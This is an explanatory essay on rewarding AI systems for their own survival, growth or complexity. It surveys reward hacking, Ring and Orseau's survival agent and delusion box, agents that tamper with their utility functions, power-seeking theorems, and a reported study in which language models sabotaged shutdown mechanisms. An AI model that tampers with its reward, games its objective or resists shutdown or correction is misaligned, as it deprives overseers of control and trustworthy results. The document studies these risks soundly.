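# Rewarding an AI system for its own growth, persistence or complexity

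## What it means to reward a system for its own growth

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. The reward usually measures something the designer wants done, such as winning a game or cleaning a room. Some designers have also rewarded a property of the system itself, such as how long it keeps running, how complex its behaviour is, how densely its parts connect or how many copies of itself it starts. The literature has no common name for a part of the reward that depends on a property of the system and not on what the system achieves in the world. It could be called a *self-referential reward term*, or a *growth term* when the property is size, persistence, complexity, connectivity or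 influence.

### Reward, return and proxies

Training changes a system's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, gives the example of a home robot learning to put away a mug. The robot gets positive reward for moves that bring it closer to placing the mug in the sink and negative reward for breaking the mug.

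Training aims to increase the return, which is the total reward over an episode (such as one game or one cleaning shift). Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, with γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. A system that receives a reward of 1 on every step forever then has a return of 1/(1−γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. Many growth terms are small, steady rewards, which add up over many steps.

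A program has to be able to compute the reward. It can't compute most of what the designer cares about, so the designer rewards a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot whose success normally rises with the amount of bleach it uses. If the designer rewards the robot for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a proxy that a system optimises hard tends to stop tracking the real aim.

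The standard real example comes from a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners, in which human players try to finish a course quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a system that researchers trained on the game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The trained system found an isolated lagoon where it could drive in a wide circle and repeatedly knock down the same three targets just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, hit other boats and drove the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

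Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that satisfies the written objective but defeats its purpose. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) defines it more formally in terms of a proxy and a true objective. Dharna and colleagues point out that the system would probably not have learned to steer the boat in circles if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or there had been no lagoon, so nobody can judge a reward by reading the reward alone. They also find that recent large models trained on internet text still fail in these ways and sometimes fail worse.

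### The form of a growth term

A reward with a growth term in it has the general form

R = T + λG

where T is the task reward, the part that measures what the designer wants done, and G is the growth term. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much a unit of G counts against a unit of T. At λ = 0 the designer pays for the task and nothing else.

Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, point out that rewards for robots are often already sums of terms, such as one for speed and another for low energy use. They call a reward internal if it serves no particular task and uses only what the robot's controller has access to: sensor readings, motor signals and the controller's own state. An external reward may use any information, including the state of the outside world. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) instead distinguishes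 rewards that depend on outward behaviour or the state of the world from rewards that depend on what goes on inside the agent, such as a reward for curiosity.

A self-referential term can fall on either side of Byrnes's line. An observer can count a system's copies from outside, while measuring how its network connects takes a look at the network. What matters more is that the quantity belongs to the system, which can therefore often change it directly, without doing any of the job. The terms differ in what G measures:

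| What G measures | A quantity the designer can pay for |
|---|---|
| Persistence | The number of steps the system keeps running before the episode ends |
| Complexity or size | How varied and structured its behaviour is, or how much it reasons before answering |
| Connectivity | Integrated information, Φ: how far a system's causal workings exceed those of its parts taken separately |
| Influence | Empowerment: how much information an agent's actions can carry into its own future observations |
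| Number of parts or copies | How many sub-agents a main model starts, each a further model instance with a piece of the task |

Persistence is the simplest of these. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the system is still running. If the task never ends, every policy receives the same discounted total, 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the term doesn't affect which policy is best. It matters when the system's actions affect when the episode ends. It then rewards delaying the end, whether the episode would end because the system falls or because it finishes the job.

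Some growth terms also carry a risk that the CoastRunners score did not, because an increase in G can cause further increases. Amodei and colleagues list self-amplifying components among the causes of reward hacking. Their example is an advertising system that shows popular ads in larger type, so that a short burst of popularity becomes permanent dominance and clicks no longer indicate which ads are useful. A system that is rewarded for its size, and can use its size to grow further, has the same kind of feedback loop.

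### Why designers add one

The most practical reason is that task reward can come too rarely to learn from. In the dungeon game NetHack, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but as Dharna and colleagues explain, wins are so rare that a learner can't learn from a reward for winning alone. Trainers therefore commonly reward the game's score, which rises each time the player kills a monster or descends a level. Adding reward for intermediate behaviour to speed up learning is called reward shaping.

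Shaping of that sort takes knowledge of the task. A growth term promises to do without it. Zahedi and colleagues paid simulated robots for predictive information, a measure that other researchers have used under the name of effective measure complexity. In its one-step form it is

I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁) = H(Sₜ₊₁) − H(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ)

where Sₜ is the robot's sensor reading at time t and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first part is large when the sensors pass through many different values. The second part subtracts whatever uncertainty about the next reading remains, given the current one. Standing still scores near zero, and so does pure noise. A robot that scores high moves in ways that are varied and yet regular, and the hope is that some of those regularities will turn out to be useful for whatever task comes along.

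A designer may also worry that a system will settle early in training on a safe, mediocre way of scoring and never try a riskier one that would score better. For example, a main model that can answer questions passably on its own has little incentive to learn to divide the work among sub-agents, because its first attempts at delegation will probably go badly. Rewarding it for parallel work encourages it to keep delegating while it learns to do so well.

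Some people consider growth or complexity good in itself. For them, G is part of what they want and needs no justification from T. They still face the proxy problem, because a program has to compute "complexity" from some formula, and a system can raise the result while losing whatever the designer admired.

These motives call for different treatment of λ. A designer who wants exploration needs G only while the system is learning, and can lower the weight to zero before training ends. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a recent example, the language model Kimi K2.5. Its main agent earned reward for the task outcome, with additional weighted rewards for real speed-up from parallel work and for sub-agents that finished their tasks. The developers reduced both additional weights to zero over the course of training, so starting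 needless sub-agents earned no extra reward by the end. They have not published enough detail for others to reproduce the result. A designer who values growth for its own sake would keep λ above zero, making G a permanent part of the objective.

Experiments by Zahedi and colleagues give some idea of how adding a growth term to the task reward can hurt performance. One of their three tasks was to swing up a pole hinged to a cart and balance it. The task reward was 2 minus the cart's distance from the centre while the pole stood within five degrees of vertical, and zero otherwise. The growth term was the predictive information in the pole's angle. The two conflict by design, since a well-balanced pole hardly moves and its angle carries almost no information. The other tasks were six-legged walking, which the learner could master quickly without the growth term, and a deliberately hard problem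 with many moving parts. From all three, the researchers concluded that adding predictive information to the task reward is not a good idea in general. It sped up learning greatly only on hard tasks, and there the robots ended up performing worse than they could have. Faster learning with a worse final result is about what one would expect from a training aid that is never removed, but the experiments used small simulated robots and one learning algorithm, so the result doesn't transfer directly to language models.

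### Growing because it helps

A system can grow even if its reward has no term for growth. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes a research system in which a main agent writes briefs and sends them to sub-agents that work in parallel. Its developers train both roles only on the final task outcome. They measure parallelism by comparing how long all the work would take in sequence with how long it takes in parallel, but this ratio doesn't affect the reward. If the main agent learns to start many sub-agents, that is because doing so led to better outcomes in training.

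A system rewarded only for its task may create as many sub-agents as one also rewarded for each sub-agent, so counting them would not distinguish the two. Once another sub-agent no longer improves the answer, the first system gains no reward from adding it, but the second still does as long as λ, the weight on the growth term, is above zero.

A reward used in training is not automatically a goal that the trained system holds. The rewards alone therefore don't show that growth is an instrumental goal (wanted as a means) in the first system and a terminal goal (wanted for its own sake) in the second. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. A robot rewarded for putting trash in a can becomes better at spotting trash and moving it, but nothing in the procedure requires it to care about the reward. Turner adds that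 training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the place a robot must reach is also the only red object around, training favours reaching red things as much as it favours getting reward.

Turner limits the argument to one family of learning methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites an objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that for a broad range of algorithms, reward is what the system optimises. In the discussion under *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes treats this as a technical question whose answer depends on the algorithm. In advance, we can say only that rewarding a system for growth strengthens behaviour that produces growth. Whether the system also comes to want growth needs separate evidence.

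### A cleaning robot with a growth term

An invented example shows how T and G interact. A cleaning robot works a 120-minute shift and takes 10 minutes to clean a room. It can also fit modules to itself, which takes 8 minutes each. The first module is a second brush, which cuts the cleaning time to 8 minutes per room. Further modules do nothing. The designer rewards the robot with 1 for each room it cleans and λ for each module it fits.

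With λ at zero, a robot that fits no modules cleans 12 rooms. A robot that fits the brush has 112 minutes left and cleans 14. A second module would reduce that to 13, so the best policy is to fit the brush and stop, which means the robot grows only as much as helps it clean more rooms.

Now suppose λ is 0.9. A robot with n modules (at least one) cleans 15 − n rooms and gets a total reward of 15 − 0.1n, so one module is still best and the office still gets 14 clean rooms. The extra reward may even help. A robot that never happened to try a module in training would have stayed at 12 rooms, and the extra reward could have led it to the brush, after which the designer could set λ to zero. But if λ is 1.1, the total reward becomes 15 + 0.1n, and the best policy is to spend the whole shift fitting fifteen modules, for a reward of 16.5 and no clean rooms. Under the best policy, the number of clean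 rooms drops from 14 to zero as λ passes 1, with no gradual decline to warn the designer.

A weight of 0.5 is no longer safe if the program that counts modules registers anything clipped to the robot's frame, and clipping on an empty casing takes one minute. At λ = 0.5, a shift spent on casings then earns 60, against 14.5 for fitting the brush and cleaning. The safe limit on λ has dropped from 1 to about 0.12, although the designer has not changed the formula. Adding empty casings is simple and useless, but it scores very high on the measure. Whether a growth term helps the work or displaces it depends on how much time or effort the system needs to gain the easiest unit of G, and on whether gaining it involves doing any of the work. Both can be worked out in this example, but nobody can list a real system's equivalents of the empty casing beforehand. The way to find them is to train the system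 and look at how it earned its reward.

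## Rewarding survival: a theoretical agent and simulated walking robots

Researchers have studied rewards for persistence both in theory and in simulators. The theoretical agent gets utility only for surviving. The simulated robots were trained to walk and earned a small extra reward for every moment they stayed upright.

### The survival agent

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to those that a shorter program can describe, and takes the action with the highest expected total future reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for working out what an agent would do if nothing limited its intelligence.

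AIXI normally stands outside its environment, as a chess player stands outside the board. Ring and Orseau put the agent's program inside the environment, which can read it and change it. On each step the agent sends out an action together with a proposed text for its own program. The environment returns an observation together with the program that will actually run next. If c₀ is the original program and cₜ is the one the environment returns at step t, the survival agent's utility is

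uₜ = 1 if cₜ = c₀, and uₜ = 0 otherwise

The agent adds this up over a fixed number of future steps, all weighted equally, so it maximises the expected number of those steps on which its program is the original one. In the formula R = T + λG, its reward has no task term T, only the growth term G.

This is stricter than the everyday sense of survival. The agent can learn, because its history of actions and observations is separate from its program. But if someone corrects a bug in the program, the agent counts as dead from then on. If the environment instead erases the program and restores it one step later, the agent loses only one unit of utility.

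Ring and Orseau argue that such an agent will stop exploring in some environments, even though it can avoid dangers better if it understands its surroundings. In their example, the agent has two actions. Action 1 leaves its program alone, while action 0 makes the environment delete the program for one step and then restore it. Once the agent has enough evidence that its environment works this way, it never tries action 0 again. If the environment then changes so that action 0 is harmless and would reveal a coming threat, the agent can't find this out. Action 1 already gives it the highest possible utility on every step, and as far as it knows, action 0 can only lower that. So it may miss information it needs to survive.

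Ring and Orseau argue for this but don't fully prove it, and their argument concerns some environments, not typical ones. The problem can also affect other agents. Ring and Orseau borrow the reasoning from earlier work on AIXI, and Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, note that ideal learners may in general explore too little. But the survival agent values discoveries only for its safety, so it has less reason than most agents to take a risk to learn something.

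An ideal learner can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate its risk of death. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that each time AIXI survives a real risk of death, it becomes more confident that there was no risk. AIXI can't correct this belief because the only evidence against it would be its own death, which it could not observe.

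### How a reward-maximiser can come to behave like it

Agents with different objectives can end up behaving like the survival agent. To show how, Ring and Orseau imagine a *delusion box*, a mechanism between the environment and the agent's senses that the agent can program to change what it observes. A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. The real-world equivalent would be reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward.

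The agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward per step it expects if it leaves the box alone. Trying to use the box is worth at least P per step, because the reward is 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). The first quantity is larger once

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

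An agent that expects 0.5 per step from honest work will therefore switch to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists.

After that the task no longer matters to it, but it can still lose the program that keeps the box set to 1. Ring and Orseau argue that, under some special conditions, the best possible reward-maximiser then acts exactly like the survival agent. The environment can replace the agent's program with only one other, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to a reward of 0. The agent can fake its reward and still see everything else about the real world. It also knows from the start how the environment works. The reward is then 1 while the original program runs and 0 once the simpleton has taken over. This is the survival agent's utility function, and since both agents look equally far ahead, they choose the same actions.

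The original agent has a reason to resist being replaced only because the simpleton would not leave the box at 1. If it did, the reward would keep coming. The original agent can also still see, so it can watch for threats. Ring and Orseau consider another agent that earns utility for predicting its next observation. This one has to overwrite its observations with predictable ones, so it can't watch for threats while it does this. They expect a reward-maximiser that has to learn about its environment to behave much like the one that already knows it, but they don't prove this.

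Everitt and colleagues describe another way to get a survival agent, in which the agent changes its utility function instead of its observations. In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it set its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. Whether it does so depends on how its designers told it to value the future. A hedonistic agent, in their terms, judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. The change is optimal for this agent because it makes the future worth 1/(1−γ), the highest value possible. After that, the agent only has to make sure nobody changes the function back.

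A "realistic" agent judges the future by its current utility function and considers how changing that function would affect its later moves. It can predict that after the change it would stop trying to win at chess, so it leaves the function alone. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they gain by it.

This is somewhat reassuring, but Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will also resist its designers when they try to correct a badly chosen goal. Their result also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its observations, so the delusion box remains a problem. They think the hedonistic agent might not care whether anyone shuts it down, but they leave open what determines whether it cares.

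### Would a capable agent protect itself anyway?

A reward for survival might seem to add nothing if agents already tend to protect themselves. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted, and that self-protection is one of them. The paper opens with a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, will resist being turned off, even though its designers gave it no goal except chess.

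Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Since this holds for a very wide range of goals, Bostrom expects many intelligent agents to pursue survival, along with a few other things that are useful for almost any purpose. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) concludes from it that even a harmless goal could bring an AI into conflict with humans, because humans may threaten its survival.

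*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses part of this mathematically. In a simple invented example, an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is shutdown, and the best policy is the one with the highest average reward in the long run. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards over the four states. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the best policy avoids it. With a thousand states, shutdown is best for only one distribution in a thousand. Turner and colleagues prove general results of this kind by considering, for any reward function, all the ways of swapping its rewards between states.

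They also define the power an agent has in a given state. Roughly, it is how well the agent could do from there on average, over a range of possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the return from the best policy starting in state s, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's score.

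The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite environments, and real AI systems rarely have optimal policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists later work that extends the theorems to a broader class of decision-makers and to goals that a system learns in training. It also notes that Turner, who wrote *Reward is not the optimization target*, has cautioned against drawing conclusions about trained systems from results about optimal policies.

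In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it by any means necessary. Money is useful for almost everything people want, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

Thorstad also tests the counting argument by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems have the odd implication that most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this, designers can neutralise a dangerous agent by telling it about Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, it is hard to see why we should learn much about shutdown from the number of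 states either.

Thorstad also criticizes the swapping of rewards. If someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, we can mathematically describe a person with those values swapped, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have turned out that way. Thorstad thinks the same is true of an AI system that can learn values and has had reasonably good training.

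Thorstad mainly criticizes the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity, and much of the criticism doesn't apply to ordinary self-protection. But the point about swapped rewards does matter for survival terms. Turner and colleagues count reward functions, but they acknowledge that a designer doesn't pick one at random. A designer who adds a large enough reward for survival has deliberately chosen a reward function under which avoiding shutdown is optimal, regardless of how common such functions are.

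Experiments suggest that language models sometimes protect their own continuation without any known reward for it. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when they were instructed not to interfere with the mechanism. In September 2026, *The Veto Variable* still left open whether trained frontier systems internally represent shutdown as a cost.

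So the objection is partly right, since self-protection can appear without a reward for it. I think that is a reason to be cautious about adding one. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) argues that any complex goal-directed system will pursue instrumental goals to some extent, and that designers should manage this tendency rather than expect to eliminate it. Rewarding survival would make the tendency harder to manage.

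### Survival as a means and survival as an end

Ring and Orseau's agents also show how the two kinds of survival differ. One of them gets utility whenever an observation surprises it. It has to keep its program intact, because after a modification it would receive only predictable observations. The survival agent needs nothing more than an intact program, but the surprise-seeker must also find something it didn't predict. Ring and Orseau conclude that the two can't be equivalent, even though both try to survive.

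The difference is clearest when completing a task ends the episode. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 on every step and discounts future rewards with γ = 0.99, so that continuing forever is worth 100. It can also complete a task worth 50, which ends the episode. The agent won't complete the task now, because it would give up 100 to get 50. It won't complete it later either, because finishing after k steps is worth 100 − 50 × 0.99ᵏ, which rises towards 100 as k increases, so waiting longer is always better.

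More generally, if the survival bonus is b per step and the task is worth T, the agent finishes at once when T is greater than b/(1−γ), and never finishes when T is smaller. For the task worth 50, a bonus of 0.4 does no harm, but with a bonus of 0.6 the agent never finishes. The largest harmless bonus shrinks as the agent looks further ahead. At γ = 0.999, the agent finishes the same task only if the bonus is below 0.05. Designers can therefore turn a harmless bonus into a harmful one by making the agent more patient.

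A time limit changes this in a way that could mislead the designer. If every episode stops after 1,000 steps, the best policy is to keep collecting the bonus and complete the task on the last step. The success rate would be perfect, so the designer would notice the problem only by checking the completion times.

Without the bonus, the agent gets 50 points for the task and nothing else. Each step of delay lowers the value of that reward by about half a point, so the agent finishes as soon as it can. It still protects itself until then. If the task takes 20 more steps, finishing is worth 50 × 0.99²⁰, or about 41 points, and the agent would give up anything less than that to prevent a shutdown. This is the self-protection that Omohundro and Bostrom predict, and it could be a serious problem. But once the task is complete, the agent places no value on its continued existence, whereas an agent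 with the bonus would still give up as much as 100 points to keep running.

The two agents would also react differently to being replaced. Bostrom points out that software agents can switch bodies or make exact copies of themselves, so they may have little reason to preserve any particular body or copy, but they do have reason to preserve their goals. An agent whose only goal is to finish its task could hand the work to a better system with the same goal. Ring and Orseau's survival agent couldn't, because a different program would then be running.

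The contrast is weaker for goals that never end. An AI that calculates digits of pi indefinitely, one of Bostrom's examples, always has a reason to keep running, with or without a survival bonus. The bonus would still matter if someone offered to replace the AI with a faster calculator, but day to day the two versions might behave the same way. Designers worried about both kinds of self-protection would need another approach, such as training agents to be neutral about how long they run.

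Designers can also add a survival bonus without meaning to. Martin and colleagues show that for agents like AIXI, death has the same value as a permanent reward of 0, because no rewards arrive after it. If all other rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent avoids certain death. If the designer shifts those rewards down until all are negative, the agent seeks death as soon as it can. In a task that can end, adding 1 to every reward is the same as adding a survival bonus of 1. Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safety device, since an agent that became clever enough to destroy itself would do so. They also note that a suicidal agent would be dangerous.

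### Is self-perpetuation the only real drive?

Some people think that every goal comes down to self-perpetuation. Spinoza wrote in the *Ethics* (1677) that each thing strives, as far as it can, to persist in its own being. A modern version of the argument is that hunger, fear and parental love evolved because ancestors who had them left more descendants, so whatever an organism seems to want, its real goal is its own continuation. On this view, a designer who rewards an AI for surviving is only making explicit a goal that any lasting system already pursues.

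I don't think this follows. A drive that evolved because it helped ancestors reproduce doesn't have to aim at survival. Pacific salmon, for example, swim upriver, spawn once and die. AI developers also select among systems, and they mostly keep the ones that are useful to them, so a system can last because it is useful, without trying to last. The result about negative rewards is also a counterexample, at least in theory, because it describes an ideally rational agent that seeks its own death. Bostrom accepts that human-like agents often value survival for its own sake, but sees no reason why an artificial agent must. Its only aim could just as well be to count the grains of sand on a beach.

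The view is more plausible for systems that copy themselves and compete without anyone choosing between them. Those better at persisting would become more common, whatever their designers built them to do. But this would be a reason to worry about self-perpetuation rather than reward it.

If self-perpetuation were the source of all other useful behaviour, rewarding a system for staying alive should teach it much of the rest, which also gives a rough practical test of the idea.

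### Walking robots that stood still

Researchers often test reinforcement learning on robots in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. The robots include a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. In the standard versions of these four tasks, the robot gets reward for moving forward and loses a little for effort. It also gets a survival bonus, a constant reward for each time step on which it hasn't fallen over.

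Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained these robots with a simple method that makes small random changes to the policy, measures their effect on the reward, and moves the policy in the directions that helped. The humanoid received a survival bonus of 5 per step, and an episode lasted up to 1,000 steps, so a humanoid that stood still for a full episode earned 5,000, minus a small penalty for the effort of balancing. If it toppled forward at the very end, it earned slightly more than 5,000.

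The method did find policies that made the robot stand still for a thousand steps. Mania and colleagues think these were probably local optima, meaning every small change lowered the score even though a very different policy would have scored higher. A robot learning to walk falls often at first, and after each fall it gets no bonus for the rest of the episode. A robot that stands still misses the reward for walking, but it has never received that reward and so can't learn from it.

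The bonus had also made published results hard to interpret. Other researchers had measured how quickly a method learned the humanoid task by how long it took to score 2,500 or 5,280. A humanoid could score 2,500 by standing still for half an episode, and nearly 5,280 by standing still for a whole one. Mania and colleagues thought such thresholds were poor measures of walking, and used 6,000 instead.

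They subtracted the survival bonus during training and added it back for evaluation, so that their scores remained comparable with others'. With this method the humanoid reached average scores above 11,500, the highest in the literature at the time. Staying upright still mattered during training, but only because a robot that has fallen can't earn any more reward for moving forward.

Mania and colleagues guess that the designers of the tasks included the bonus to help a different type of training method. Many methods train policies that choose actions partly at random, which keeps the robot moving and makes it less likely to settle into standing still. If they are right, whether the bonus helps a robot learn to walk or leaves it standing still depends on the training method.

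A reward can also contain a survival bonus that nobody intended. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this in imitation learning, where a system learns by copying an expert. In the methods they studied, a second program called a discriminator estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert. A common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative and is larger when the move looks more like the expert's. The end of the episode has a reward of 0. The system therefore gains by delaying the end, even when the expert was trying to finish quickly.

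Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with a task that takes the expert two moves, from a first state to a second and from there to the goal. The learner can instead return from the second state to the first and then repeat the expert's route. The backward move earns a reward close to zero because the expert never makes it, but the learner gets the reward for the first move twice. With the paper's values (about 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the last, and γ = 0.99), the direct route is worth about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06. The detour would be worse only if the reward for the first move were less than about 2 percent of the reward for the last.

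They also tried a reward that contained no information about the task. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the one-legged hopper received the same positive reward on every step and learned nothing from the expert. It scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than a system trained to copy the expert's actions directly. This is the closest test here of whether survival alone can teach a skill, but most of the hopper's score may have come from a survival bonus. The standard score includes a bonus of 1 per step, so a hopper that stays up for 1,000 steps gets 1,000 points without going anywhere.

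The opposite choice of reward, log(D), is never positive, so systems trained on it tend to end the episode early to avoid further losses. Martin and colleagues found the same dependence on the reward's sign in theory. Kostrikov and colleagues solved the problem by having the system also learn a reward for the end state, instead of leaving it at 0. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach for a block or push one block next to another as quickly as possible. The arm learned quickly with their full method, but it completely failed to learn from 600 human demonstrations when it had the always-positive reward and no learned reward for the end state.

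An older and better-known case had no survival bonus either. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy published a program that plays old Nintendo games. It uses a recording of a person playing to identify which numbers in the console's memory tend to go up, then searches for button presses that increase them further. It played Tetris badly, and just before the pieces reached the top and ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused. Its objective didn't include staying alive, but losing would have made the numbers worse, while pausing kept them the same.

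Robot benchmarks still use the survival bonus. Gymnasium, the successor to the software that Mania and colleagues used, gives the humanoid 5 per step and the hopper, walker and ant 1 per step by default. The latest versions of the tasks fixed an error that had let robots collect the bonus on steps when they didn't meet the conditions for it. The standard episode is still 1,000 steps long, so the bonus alone can give a humanoid 5,000, and a humanoid with that score may not have learned to walk.

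## Rewarding complexity and learning progress

A program can easily count the steps for which a walking robot stays upright. Complexity is harder to measure, because the word refers to several different properties and a designer has to choose a formula for one of them. Most of the simple formulas give a very high score to some simple and useless state or behaviour, such as the cleaning robot clipping empty casings to its frame.

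### Measures of complexity and how to cheat them

The best-known measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs a given piece of data and then stops. A string of a million ones has very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of flips. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. An AI system rewarded for the Kolmogorov complexity of its memory could therefore get close to the maximum reward by filling its memory with random bits.

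Nobody can use this measure exactly because, as Schmidhuber (2008) notes in *Driven by Compression Progress*, there is no general way to find the shortest program for a given piece of data. A designer would have to run an ordinary compression program and count the bits in the compressed file, which can give far too high an estimate. For example, a short program can compute the digits of π, but a compressor that looks for statistical patterns compresses them no better than random digits.

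Parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a neural network, is much easier to compute but also easier to inflate. A system could add a billion parameters that connect to nothing without changing its behaviour.

Logical depth, which Charles Bennett introduced in 1988, measures a program's running time instead of its length. An object's depth is roughly how long the shortest program that produces it, or one nearly as short, takes to run. A list of coin flips is shallow because its shortest program just prints a stored list. A string of a million ones is also shallow because a short program can print it quickly. A deep object has a short description but takes a long time to compute from it. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but a computer needs a great deal of time to work out a table of perfect endgame moves from them.

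*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) describes the depth of an object x with a curve. For each time limit, the curve gives the length of the shortest program that produces x within that limit. When the limit is very tight, only a program that contains a copy of x can finish. As the limit rises, shorter but slower programs finish in time and the curve drops. For a deep object, the curve is still dropping at very large time limits.

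Random bits don't help a system that earns reward for depth. Bennett showed that a quick process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one, so the system has to do a long computation. But the computation doesn't need a purpose. The system can put a number through a scrambling formula a trillion times and store the result, as long as the formula has no shortcut. The system also gains by running longer, so a reward for depth is partly a reward for persistence.

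Sophistication was meant to separate structure from noise. It splits a description of x into a model, which contains the regularities, and a remainder, which contains the random detail. One way to do this is to let the model be a set A of strings that includes x, and the remainder a number that picks x out of the set. The full description then takes

K(A) + log₂|A|

bits, where K(A) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the set and |A| is the number of strings in it. Sophistication is the smallest K(A) for which this total is about as short as possible. For a million coin flips, A can be the set of all strings of that length, which takes very few bits to describe, so sophistication is close to zero. It is close to zero for a million ones as well.

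This rules out the obvious cheats, but the exact measure is so strict that it might leave a designer with nothing to reward. If a short program produces x with the help of coin flips, that program can serve as the model, however intricate x looks. Even a forest would have low sophistication if simple physical laws and chance produced it. Practical estimates are looser and easier to cheat. Suppose a designer trains networks to predict what a system will do, and rewards the system for the size of the smallest network that predicts it well. The system could generate a large random table once and act on it repeatedly, and any network that predicted it well would have to store the table.

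### Complexity as the goal of a powerful AI

Some people have suggested measures like these as an objective for AI, or as a standard for judging a future that AI brings about. One defender of technological progress as a good in itself proposed sophistication or integrated information (a measure of how connected a system is) as a reasonable proxy for that progress. They argued that pleasure and suffering are much vaguer, because adding them up requires first deciding which things in the universe count as individuals. A critic replied that the smoothness of the universe would be even easier to define, and that this is no reason to maximise it. The critic also asked about two futures with equally advanced technology but different amounts of suffering. A measure of complexity might give no reason to prefer either.

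Another proposal tried to tie complexity to people. Let u be the future state of the universe and h a record of humanity so far. D(u) is the logical depth of u, and D(u/h) is its depth for someone who already has h. The proposer wanted a powerful AI to favour futures that build on what humanity has already worked out, so that killing everyone would waste valuable computation. The original formula was

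D(u/h) / D(u)

This score can give the AI a reason to wipe out humanity. Suppose D(h) is 60. In one future, human culture continues and u has a depth of 100. Having h reduces that depth by 60, so D(u/h) is 40 and the score is 0.4. In another future, the AI wipes out humanity and runs unrelated calculations, also to a depth of 100. Here h doesn't reduce the depth, so the score is 1.

During the discussion, the proposer noticed that the formula was wrong and replaced it with (D(h) + D(u/h)) / D(u). This gives 1 for the future with human culture and 1.6 for the one without, so it still wrongly ranks the future without human culture higher. The next suggestion was D(u) − D(u/h), which gives 60 for the future with human culture and 0 for the one without.

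That ranking is correct, but the new formula is still easy to maximise. Having h can't save much more than the 60 units of work that went into producing it. An AI could reach that limit by keeping a copy of the human record on a disk and doing nothing else, even if no one were still alive, because the copy has a depth of about 60 and anyone who has h can reproduce it at once.

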